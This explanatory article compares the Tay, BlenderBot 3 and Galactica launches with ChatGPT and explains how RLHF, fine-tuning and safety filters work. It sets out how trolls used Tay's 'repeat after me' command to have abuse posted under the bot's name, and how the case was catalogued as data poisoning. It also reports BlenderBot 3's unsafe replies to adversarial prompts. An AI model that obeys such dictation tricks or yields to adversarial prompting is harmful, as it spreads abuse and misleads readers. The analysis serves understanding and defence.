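# Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, and what human-feedback training changed after them

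## How chatbots are trained, and what human feedback adds

Microsoft and Meta released three text-generating systems, Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, to the public between 2016 and 2022, and each caused a scandal within days. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, posted racist and sexist messages. BlenderBot 3, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, made offensive and untrue remarks. Galactica, also from Meta, wrote scientific text on request and cited papers that did not exist. OpenAI then released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it stayed online even though it also made things up.

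Many people credit the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare a chatbot's replies and developers train the chatbot towards the ones people prefer. The New York Times, in *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* (2023), compared Galactica with ChatGPT, described the underlying technology as the same, and attributed the contrast to how OpenAI had refined its bot. Wolfe, in *The Story of RLHF*, counts the method among the biggest causes of the boom in generative AI. Huyen (2023) came across two other explanations more often than RLHF, namely scale and the move from a bare prompt box to a chat window. All three explanations could be partly right, but we cannot tell from the launches alone how much each factor contributed, because the systems differed in nearly everything.

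The dates below for BlenderBot 3 come from *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the chatbot's developers. The dates for Galactica and ChatGPT come from VentureBeat (2023).

- 23 March 2016: Microsoft launches Tay and takes it offline after about 16 hours.
- 5 August 2022: Meta opens BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, and is still collecting conversations from it after 17 November.
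- Mid-November 2022: Meta puts up a Galactica demo and removes it on 17 November, after two or three days.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next in real text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

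Nothing in the procedure rewards truth or decency. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. If a user types the opening of a racist rant, the most likely continuation in web text is more of the rant, and a good base model will produce it. If a user types a question, the most likely continuation may be another question, because questions often appear in lists.

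How much abusive text a chatbot produces depends a good deal on the text it was trained on. BlenderBot 3 started from OPT-175B, a Meta base model whose training text included a large collection of Reddit discussions. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific material, 83% of it from papers (*Galactica*, 2022). They tested OPT-175B and Galactica on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of sentences in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would give the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability half the time. OPT-175B did so in 69.5% of pairs and Galactica in 60.5%, and Taylor and colleagues think Reddit is a likely reason for the gap.

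Cleaner data did much less for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, the largest Galactica model chose the right answer 26% of the time, against 21% for OPT-175B. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data alone cannot explain why language models do poorly on the test. A better explanation is how the models generate text. After the words "as shown by", the probable next tokens form a citation with a plausible surname and title, and the model has no list of real papers to check it against. A developer can therefore remove most of the abuse from the training text and still get a model that invents references.

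### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token training, but on example replies that people have written or chosen instead of web pages. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, which came from both the contractors and OpenAI's customers. The set held about 13,000 prompts, which is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of tokens in the base model's training. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the set 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting the exact wording of human answers it had not seen, but people's ratings of its replies kept rising. This mismatch is part of the case for training on preferences directly.

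Meta also fine-tuned BlenderBot 3. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, list the public datasets used, which cover small talk, question answering, empathetic conversation and booking-style tasks. The bot that journalists criticized in August 2022 was therefore no longer a raw base model.

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many different requests paired with good answers, so that the model does what a user asks even when the request is new. Two research projects, FLAN and T0, did this by rewriting existing language-processing datasets as instructions. Such datasets cover classification and question answering well, but these tasks made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues, who tuned models on the FLAN and T0 data for comparison, give this mismatch as one reason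 contractors preferred InstructGPT.

Galactica skipped this stage. Its developers mixed task prompts into the original training text, where they made up about 0.3% of the tokens, and described instruction tuning as likely useful follow-up work. A year after the launch, Galactica's lead author called Meta's public demo "a base model without checks" in a comment that Willison (2023) reprinted. According to the same comment, one purpose of the demo was to find out what scientists would ask, because those queries would be useful for instruction tuning and RLHF, the training that people now credit for ChatGPT.

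### Learning from comparisons

Example replies show a model what to write but not what to avoid. RLHF adds that information to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Researchers first developed it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, then used it to train models that summarise text. By 2022, OpenAI was applying it to general requests.

People first compare replies. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI gathered these rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

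These pairs train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and a reply y and outputs a single number, r(x,y). OpenAI built it from the fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, the part that produces words. For each pair, training lowers this loss:

−log σ( r(x,y_preferred) − r(x,y_rejected) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, here converting the gap between two rewards into the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and if the person did prefer that reply, the loss is 0.31. If the person preferred the other reply, the gap is −1, the predicted chance for that reply was 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore corrects the reward model most when it has scored the rejected reply higher.

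The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A high reward means that a reply is better than the alternatives according to these raters, but it doesn't guarantee that the reply is true or safe. A rater who cannot spot an invented citation may well prefer the reply that contains it. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it listed the lack of any source of truth during reinforcement learning among the reasons false answers were hard to fix. Human preferences are also noisy, which makes them hard to predict. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

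The instructions to the raters matter just as much. RLHF trains a chatbot to score higher, and whether a higher score means a safer chatbot depends on what the raters were told to reward. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. It asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

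In the last stage the chatbot practises against the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) draws a prompt, has the chatbot write a reply, gets a score from the reward model and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more probable. No person reads these replies. Training maximises the average of

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot now gives to reply y, and π_start(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage. The reward term pulls towards replies that people would like. The other term charges for drift. If training has made a reply ten times as probable as before, the logarithm is 2.3 and the charge is 2.3β. Averaged over the chatbot's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

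The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly matches human preferences. A chatbot trained hard enough to maximise its reward will produce replies that score well but that nobody likes. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on this over-optimisation and partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-token training on the original training text, because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on several standard tests.

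The objective's ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two replies were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1. When the chatbot gives one of the two, it gives the higher-reward reply 73% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.5. RLHF thus shifts probability among replies that the starting model could already produce. Abusive replies become rare but remain possible, and the chatbot does not gain facts that the base model never learned, even if raters would have liked them.

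Reinforcement learning is only one way of using people's judgements, and BlenderBot 3 was trained partly on human feedback without it. Meta had crowdworkers talk to smaller bots, rate the replies, say what had gone wrong and suggest something better, such as an improved search query. Shuster and colleagues then used the suggested corrections as extra examples for supervised fine-tuning. For a successor, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model and used it with a loss function that makes bad replies less probable, again without PPO. BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT therefore both used human feedback, but in different ways, a fact missing from the popular before-and-after story.

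### Layers around the model

Fine-tuning and RLHF change the model's parameters. Developers also add protections that act on the text going into or coming out of the model, without changing its parameters.

BlenderBot 3 had a well-documented set of safeguards. A safety classifier, which was a separate neural network, used the conversation so far to label messages as safe or unsafe. A keyword list caught words that the classifier might miss. Both checked the user's message as well as the bot's reply, and if either flagged a message, the bot changed the subject with an unrelated remark. Self-harm and medical topics such as covid triggered replies that staff had prepared in advance. For BlenderBot 2, Meta had tried to train safe behaviour into the model itself. Shuster and colleagues chose a separate classifier for BlenderBot 3 because it was safer and no less engaging in their tests.

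Unlike training, a system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. It is a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model reads before the user's message, so it steers the model through ordinary next-token prediction. Ouyang and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's request, and contractors clearly preferred GPT-3's replies with the best text they found to its replies without it.

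ChatGPT also launched with a separate content filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, which warned about or blocked some unsafe material. OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. Galactica's demo had some kind of filter too. Vice reported that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. This fits with the lead author's phrase about a lack of checks, because blocking a topic doesn't test whether answers on permitted topics are true. These filters make it harder to judge the effect of training, because a refusal can look the same to a user whether it came from RLHF or from a filter.

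Tay's training is the hardest of the three to describe because Microsoft disclosed little about it. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) mentions "a lot of filtering", user studies and stress tests, but does not explain how the bot worked. According to Fortune (2016), the company disclosed only that it had used public data, AI and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quoted Tay's website, which added that the team had anonymised and filtered the data. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* repeated the site's claim that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it. That suggests online learning, meaning updates to a model from the messages it receives while in use, but Microsoft never published the mechanism. It is also unknown whether Tay composed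 its replies word by word or picked them from a stock. Tay cannot have had RLHF, which came a year later, or the transformer, the 2017 network design that BlenderBot 3, Galactica and ChatGPT all use.

In the table, "unpublished" means that the developer did not say whether the system had the feature, and "none described" means that a technical paper describes the system but does not mention the feature.

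| | Tay (2016) | BlenderBot 3 (2022) | Galactica (2022) | ChatGPT (at launch, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unpublished | OPT-175B | Galactica, up to 120 billion parameters | A GPT-3.5 model, size unpublished |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unpublished | Yes, on dialogue tasks | No | Yes |
| Instruction tuning | Unpublished | No broad set of instructions | No; task prompts in the original training text | Yes, with InstructGPT's data |
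| RLHF | No | No; human corrections as supervised examples | No | Yes |
| Online learning | Advertised; mechanism unpublished | No; retraining in batches | None described | Unpublished |
| Safety classifier | Filtering of an unpublished kind | Yes, on both sides of the conversation | Topic filter of an unpublished kind | Yes, the Moderation API |
| Keyword list | Unpublished | Yes | Unpublished | Unpublished |
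| Canned replies | Yes, on some news topics | Yes | None described | Unpublished |
| System prompt | Unpublished | None described | None described | Unpublished |

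## Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot of 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in what it called conversational understanding. People could talk to the bot on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. In *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2016) reported on launch day that Tay imitated how 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media. It joked, used slang, captioned photos and had a profile picture of a young woman. Microsoft credited the work to an experimental lab run by Lili Cheng, whose selfie Tay captioned with a joke about her age.

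That same day, Tay posted tweets that praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust, called for genocide and insulted women, including the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online harassment. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst of them. Shortly after midnight, Tay posted a goodnight message and stopped. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), it had sent more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours.

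Microsoft never disclosed how many of Tay's 96,000 tweets were abusive. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) calls the percentage "troubling" but gives no figure, and the famous examples are those that shocked people enough to take screenshots. We therefore know what kinds of abuse Tay produced, but we can't compare its rate of abuse with those of later chatbots.

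On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published an apology, which Vanian (2016) covered in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He called the failure to prevent the attack a "critical oversight" but did not say what Microsoft had overlooked. He promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

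Tay came back online five days later, on 30 March. It tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers (Fortune, 2016). The wording looks like a stock reply to users who write too quickly, so the bot had probably started answering itself. Microsoft made the account private and told CNBC that it had put Tay online by mistake during testing. It never relaunched Tay, but released a more restricted chatbot, Zo, later that year.

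### The safeguards Tay had

Besides the filtering and stress tests that Lee's post listed, Tay had answers prewritten by staff on some sensitive topics. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold.

Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video game industry, was apparently another such topic. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) describes a sustained effort to get Tay to support the campaign. After one tweet that seemed to support it, Tay began answering questions about Gamergate with nearly identical condemnations. The newspaper thought staff had intervened during the day. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who investigated Tay on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), thought the replies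 came from a rule against trolling. Either would explain the repeated wording.

Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* concluded that Tay had no filter on its words. That contradicts Lee, but it is understandable, because one tweet that Microsoft deleted called for genocide and contained a racist slur and an antisemitic one. Even a short list of banned words, applied to outgoing tweets, would have stopped it, so either Microsoft had no such list or this text bypassed it.

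The stress tests may have had the wrong aim. Lee wrote that their specific purpose was to make talking to Tay a positive experience. Developers can learn from such tests whether friendly users enjoy the bot, but they learn little about what hostile users can make it do.

### The "repeat after me" command

The cause of Tay's failure matters for the comparison with ChatGPT, because RLHF would not have fixed every possible cause. RLHF changes only what a model composes, so if Tay had a command that copied users' words straight into tweets, Microsoft would have had to remove the command or filter its output. If users were retraining Tay as they talked to it, the obvious remedy was to stop the updates or check messages before training on them.

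Microsoft changed its explanation over two days. On 24 March it told Business Insider that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected how people were treating the bot. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) quotes another statement, in which Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Lee then wrote that an attack had exploited a vulnerability. An attack certainly took place, but "vulnerability" could mean a copying command, a learning system that accepted anything, or a weak filter.

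Thomas reconstructed part of the attack from threads on /pol/, a board on the website 4chan where many users enjoy provoking people. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours, users goaded the bot more or less at random, apparently without knowing how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered an undocumented command, "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on the board.

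When a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay answered that it would do its best, then posted the text the user sent next as its own tweet. The user could share a screenshot of that tweet alone, which made it look like Tay's opinion. Davi Ottenheimer, who spotted the trick early, argues in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that users had almost always dictated Tay's objectionable tweets. Ottenheimer reported analysing tens of thousands of tweets, but published only a small sample and acknowledged that it was not random. The Verge also found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, while Business Insider said that some were, but not all.

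Thomas suspected that programmers had added the command for their own use during development and forgotten to remove it. After a reader mentioned older chatbots built with AIML, a language for scripting replies, Thomas found the same command in files for ALICE, an open-source bot. Microsoft could have taken the command from that public library or written it from scratch, so the analysis is weaker than the scientific proof Ottenheimer called it. Thomas had no access to Tay's code and described the claims as extrapolations.

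Tay also produced abuse that no one had dictated through the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas recovered the thread from Google's cache and found no instruction to repeat anything. The Verge reached the same conclusion about two contradictory tweets on Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, one praising her and the other transphobic. A reporter for MIT Technology Review got a remark about rape on launch day after doubting that Tay could summarise a Wikipedia entry.

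### Whether users taught Tay

In the popular account, users taught Tay to be racist through online learning. IEEE Spectrum reported that Tay "internalized" abusive language from trolls and repeated it unprompted. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025), a university teaching case, describes a user suggesting to Tay that Jews were behind the 9/11 attacks, and Tay asserting this in a tweet soon afterwards. That sequence fits online learning, but it also fits a user dictating the tweet or a bot echoing the message it has just read, neither of which would change what Tay wrote to other people.

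Microsoft did not make clear in its advertising which of these it meant. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the promise that Tay would get smarter, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". A developer told BuzzFeed on launch day that Tay would get smarter in how it could speak "to you", a remark that Walker (2016) reprinted. Vanian likewise reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. A bot could do all this by keeping notes on each user, without changing the model's parameters or letting one person's notes affect anyone else's chats.

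If Tay was updating one model for everybody, abuse from trolls should have appeared in its replies to people who had not provoked it. Thomas originally wrote in a blog post that this had happened, with dictated text entering Tay's language system and coming out again in later conversations. Thomas then searched for examples, found none and retracted the claim in an update. The dictated text seemed to appear only right after the command.

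IEEE Spectrum's only example of unprompted learning is the Gervais reply, and the article doesn't identify any earlier message telling Tay that Hitler invented atheism. Thomas thought the reply looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that draws on a large body of text and wrongly joins related words. Tay's opinions were also inconsistent. The Verge found that, within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a cult and a cancer and also professed love for it. That doesn't look like a bot steadily adopting the trolls' views, though users encouraging opposing views could also have produced these tweets.

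Online learning can ruin a chatbot. Thomas reprinted a developer's account of a bot that turned racist a day or two after going live. Using the logs, the developer traced this to one particularly vitriolic user. Tay's logs would probably show whether users corrupted it in the same way, but Microsoft has not published them.

The explanation that Tay learned from its users nevertheless became part of the security literature. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, released a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, announced in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* lists Tay as a case of poisoning, an attack that corrupts the data a system learns from, and states outright that Tay used conversations with Twitter users as training data.

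This entry cites only Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article. It names nobody as the party that reported the case, whereas other entries about Microsoft's systems name Microsoft. It could still rest on inside knowledge, since Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue. A later version, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, adds that trolls used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset and that Tay then repeated abuse to innocent users. Thomas had made and withdrawn essentially the same claim in March 2016.

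### Toxic before launch

In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity (2016) blamed Tay's original training data. He argued that the bot was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet" and that it may have done no online learning at all.

Merity's main evidence is that some of Tay's replies duplicated earlier tweets. One witty reply matched a tweet from a month before. Merity says many of the replies that drew the most attention, for being clever or offensive, also matched older posts, most of them almost exactly.

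A bot can do this without anyone teaching it after launch. Merity guessed that Tay used a recurrent neural network, which processes the previous tweet and then generates a reply word by word. Such a network can overfit, memorising stretches of its training text and repeating one when given a suitable question. Google had trained a similar model on film and television subtitles. Journalists got excited about its answers on morality and the purpose of life, which were essentially film dialogue.

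Tay may have had a different design that would produce duplicates even more readily. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed without proof to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research, described it as a search engine. A program that replies with old tweets it finds would repeat itself constantly.

Merity's account explains the abuse that nobody dictated well. MIT Technology Review also said that Tay had trained on nasty tweets, but cited no source. Microsoft said it had filtered Tay's data, but filters can miss abusive tweets. However, Merity showed only one Tay tweet that matched an older tweet, and it was a witty reply rather than an abusive one. Even a perfect match would not prove that the older tweet was in the training data, because a troll could have found an old joke and dictated it to Tay. Ruling that out would require the training set or the full threads around many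 duplicates.

Photo captions were another weak point. Merity noted that Tay's captions for faces came from a small number of phrases, so users could look for a picture that would produce an embarrassing caption, without teaching Tay anything or telling it what to say. Merity also thought a swear filter would have caught most of the worst cases, even if some insulting replies still got through.

This evidence suggests that users dictated many of the worst tweets and that Tay produced others from material it already had. Tay may also have learned from users while it was running, but the tweets these writers examined can all be explained without that. Nobody outside Microsoft can work out how much each cause contributed without the logs, the training data and a description of how Tay worked. RLHF might have reduced the abuse Tay produced by itself, but it wouldn't have affected the dictated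 tweets if the command bypassed the model.

### XiaoIce in China

Microsoft had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and Lee wrote that the company had hoped to repeat its success with Tay. Vanian put XiaoIce's audience at 15 million people on the social network Weibo. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce after losing a job or having their heart broken.

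Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later described Tay as XiaoIce brought to the United States under a new name, according to NDTV. If Tay was literally that, the same chatbot thrived in one country and failed within a day in another, which would suggest that the users and the setting mattered more than the technology. New America similarly notes that XiaoIce operated where free speech was more restricted.

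But Tay and XiaoIce differed in more than their users. They spoke different languages, so they must have learned from different text. XiaoIce had been running for more than a year when Tay launched, which gave Microsoft time to find and fix faults. It is unclear whether XiaoIce had a command like "repeat after me". Censors may also have removed offensive posts before many people saw them, in which case the lack of scandal would be weak evidence of how XiaoIce behaved. Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce came from a far less hostile setting, which helps explain the company's confidence.

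### A duty of care for software that learns

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) used Tay to argue that learning software, which they define as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions, demands more care from its developers than other software does. Ordinary software stays the same after release until its developers change it, and somebody understands the code well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing after release, typically inside a neural network that its developers cannot interpret, so they cannot be confident about how it will behave and may struggle to repair it when it misbehaves.

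Developers know all this in advance, so Miller and colleagues argue that not knowing what a program will do is no excuse. In their view, Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular attack, but it should have expected Tay to do something unexpected, and taking the bot offline afterwards was only a reaction.

The paper recommends that developers control what such software learns from at first, test and filter it more than other software, and be open about what they do not understand. It also calls for better regulation and for something like the review boards that vet university experiments on people. Its example of a safer design is Candid, a social media app whose learning software scored people's posts and held back the worst, so the software could learn about conversation without publishing anything itself.

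Miller and colleagues also think that staff should have monitored Tay so closely in its first 24 hours that the public saw none of the abuse. That would have meant approving tweets before they went out. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each tweet, Tay's average output would have kept about 17 reviewers busy. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, or made Tay tweet more slowly.

The paper assumes that Tay learned from its users. If it did not, Tay was not learning software by the paper's own definition, and it is a poor example of the special danger of such software. A forgotten command would be an ordinary defect. Thomas thought normal quality checks should have caught that kind of defect, and developers already have a duty to carry out those checks.

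If the cause was toxic training data, more of the argument would hold. If Tay was a neural network, it was hard to interpret even if its parameters never changed after launch, and no one could have listed its possible replies beforehand. But the same is true of BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, so the extra duty would apply to any chatbot whose replies its developers cannot predict, whether or not it learns from the public. Miller and colleagues could still answer that Microsoft presented Tay as a bot that learned from the people it talked to, and should have prepared for the risks of the product it thought it was releasing.

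## BlenderBot 3 and its published conversation logs

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public on 5 August 2022, and three days later Fortune reported that it was repeating antisemitic stereotypes. The start resembled Tay's, but BlenderBot 3 is much better documented. Meta published a technical report, the code, the fine-tuning data and several hundred thousand conversations that users had agreed to share, and it paid people to judge a sample of the messages. We can therefore estimate how often an ordinary user got an offensive reply, which we can't do for Tay.

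### The launch and the headlines

Users of the demo had to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements. According to the launch post by Shuster and colleagues, users also had to agree not to provoke such statements on purpose.

Over the first weekend, BlenderBot 3 gave users many offensive or false replies. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) described screenshots posted by Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In one, the bot wrote that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". In others, it claimed that Donald Trump was still president. *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022) reported that the bot made a similar claim to CNN's reporters and told them there was "definitely a lot of evidence" that the election was stolen.

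The bot was also rude about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, collected its remarks about him, which included "a good businessman" in one chat and "too creepy and manipulative" in another. Such contradictions are normal for a language model, since a different conversation makes a different reply probable.

Some of the bot's odder replies came from a design choice. It told CNN that it was alive, human and married, and told other people that it was a Christian and a plumber. Xu and colleagues explain that Meta meant the model to play a human character. Claiming to be married fits that role, but the role suited a public demo badly because users could not easily tell which statements the bot was supposed to make up.

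The election claims are harder to explain. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, suggested to CNN that Trump was president in most of the bot's training text. That may be right, but BlenderBot 3 could also search the internet for the current president. Either it did not search, or it found the wrong pages or failed to use the right ones. None of the three articles identifies what it retrieved.

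Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, answered the critics on 8 August in a note that Meta added to the launch post. She called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that researchers need public demos to build robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. According to Pineau, users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate (fewer than 300 messages), 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

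Meyer thought the defence "fair enough" and noted how attitudes had changed since Microsoft removed Tay. The argument for collecting data is reasonable, but the 0.11% figure is weak evidence of good behaviour. It counts only what users reported, and Meta's later analysis found a rate about ten times as high.

### A demo that stayed online

Many people expected Meta to withdraw BlenderBot 3. The forum post *Hey, look! Meta/Facebook Has an AI Chatbot, and It's Really Dumb* (2022) reprinted a tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, advising the curious to try it "now before they take it down". People who remember only the headlines might assume that Meta did.

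The BlenderBot 3 site kept collecting conversations after Meta removed Galactica on 17 November 2022. Xu and colleagues analysed the conversations from launch day to that date. The full set they released holds more than 353,000 conversations, about 125,000 more than they analysed. Meta later put BlenderBot 3x, the successor trained on this material, on the same site and gathered public feedback on it.

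It is unclear when or why Meta closed the demo. Its papers on the chatbot give no closing date or reason, and the undated project page by Shuster and colleagues still lists the demo as live. Meta may have had enough data, or no longer wanted to pay to run such a large model. The August headlines are an unlikely cause, since the site stayed online for more than three months after them.

Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online for months despite criticism, but removed the Galactica demo after two or three days. Whether a chatbot is withdrawn depends on what the developer will tolerate and hopes to gain, so a list of withdrawn chatbots is a poor guide to which ones behaved worst.

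### How BlenderBot 3 wrote a reply

BlenderBot 3's base model, OPT-175B, was about 58 times the size of the model behind BlenderBot 2. Meta fine-tuned it on the dialogue datasets described earlier and on a new collection of more than 20,000 conversations between people and bots, covering over 1,000 skills such as finding a recipe. Meta also used two safety datasets. BAD contains conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies, and SaFeRDialogues contains graceful responses to a person who objects to something offensive.

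The model produced each reply in several steps:

- It decided whether to search the internet and, if so, wrote a query.
- It picked out useful information from the pages that the search engine returned.
- It decided whether to look in its long-term memory, a store of notes about the user and about the bot's own character.
- It wrote the reply, using the conversation so far and whatever it had found.

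One neural network carried out all of these steps, and a short code in its input marked which one to do. Users could click on a message to see the search results or memories behind it, and a separate page listed the notes the bot had stored.

The safety classifier and keyword list then checked the reply. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the interface displayed a notice when the classifier was triggered. It was worded as a message from the system, not the bot, so users could see that a filter had changed the subject.

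BlenderBot 3 did no online learning, unlike Tay in the popular account. Meta advertised a chatbot that improved through conversation, and Hearing reported that it "learns from conversations it has", but a chat could only add notes to the bot's memory. Meta later used the stored conversations to train a new version. Trolls therefore could not have retrained the model over its first weekend. Its offensive replies came from what it had learned before launch, from pages it found, or from following the user's lead within a conversation.

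The launch post also makes human feedback look more important to the released bot than it was. It presents a method called Director as part of Meta's approach, but according to the technical report by Shuster and colleagues, the released version did not yet have it. That version's only training on human feedback was fine-tuning on people's suggested corrections. Director gives a language model a second output, a classifier trained on good and bad replies, which estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply. The model then favours tokens that are both likely and rated well by the classifier, which would have steered the bot away from offensive or nonsensical wording as it wrote.

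### Tests before the launch

The technical report compares BlenderBot 3 with untuned OPT-175B. The comparison is useful because both models had the same original training and neither had a safety classifier. When the preceding conversation was safe, BlenderBot 3 gave unsafe replies 1.1% of the time and OPT-175B 5.0%. When the prompts were unsafe and adversarial, BlenderBot 3 did worse, giving unsafe replies 27.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for OPT-175B.

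In the safety tests, the raw model did better than OPT-175B in safe conversations but worse on adversarial prompts, which journalists and trolls were going to supply. The launch post nevertheless summarises the results as an improvement on OPT-175B.

Neither difference is very reliable. All four percentages match whole numbers of replies out of 180, which would mean 2 unsafe replies against 9 in the safe setting and 50 against 40 in the adversarial one. In the adversarial setting, two equally safe models would differ by ten or more replies by chance roughly one time in five. These figures therefore don't establish that fine-tuning made the model worse under attack, but they give no sign that it helped there.

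One plausible reason it might not have is that most of the fine-tuning conversations were friendly, and a good partner in a friendly conversation takes up the other person's subject and mood. A model that learns to do this may also go along with someone ranting about an ethnic group, which is the wrong response, and the safety datasets may have been too small a part of the training to teach the exception. Shuster and colleagues did not test this explanation.

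Meta also had people compare BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT on questions about current events. The launch post calls the opponent GPT-3, but the technical report identifies it as InstructGPT. Judges found BlenderBot 3's answers more up to date 82% of the time and more specific 76% of the time. BlenderBot 3 could search the internet, while InstructGPT had only training text that ended before the events, so the result shows the value of search but is weak evidence of which company trained its model better. An up-to-date, specific answer can also be false, as the election claims had shown.

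### The conversation logs

Between 5 August and 17 November 2022, BlenderBot 3 wrote 2,762,243 messages in 227,637 conversations, about 12 per conversation. Xu and colleagues report two measures of how many were inappropriate.

The user flag rate comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to the bot's messages. As Meta (2022) explained at launch, users who clicked thumbs-down could choose a reason, such as rude, off-topic or nonsensical. The annotator rate comes from paid crowdworkers who judged a sample of about 13,000 messages, roughly half of them written by users. Three crowdworkers labeled each message good or bad and gave a reason if it was bad, and the majority decided the label.

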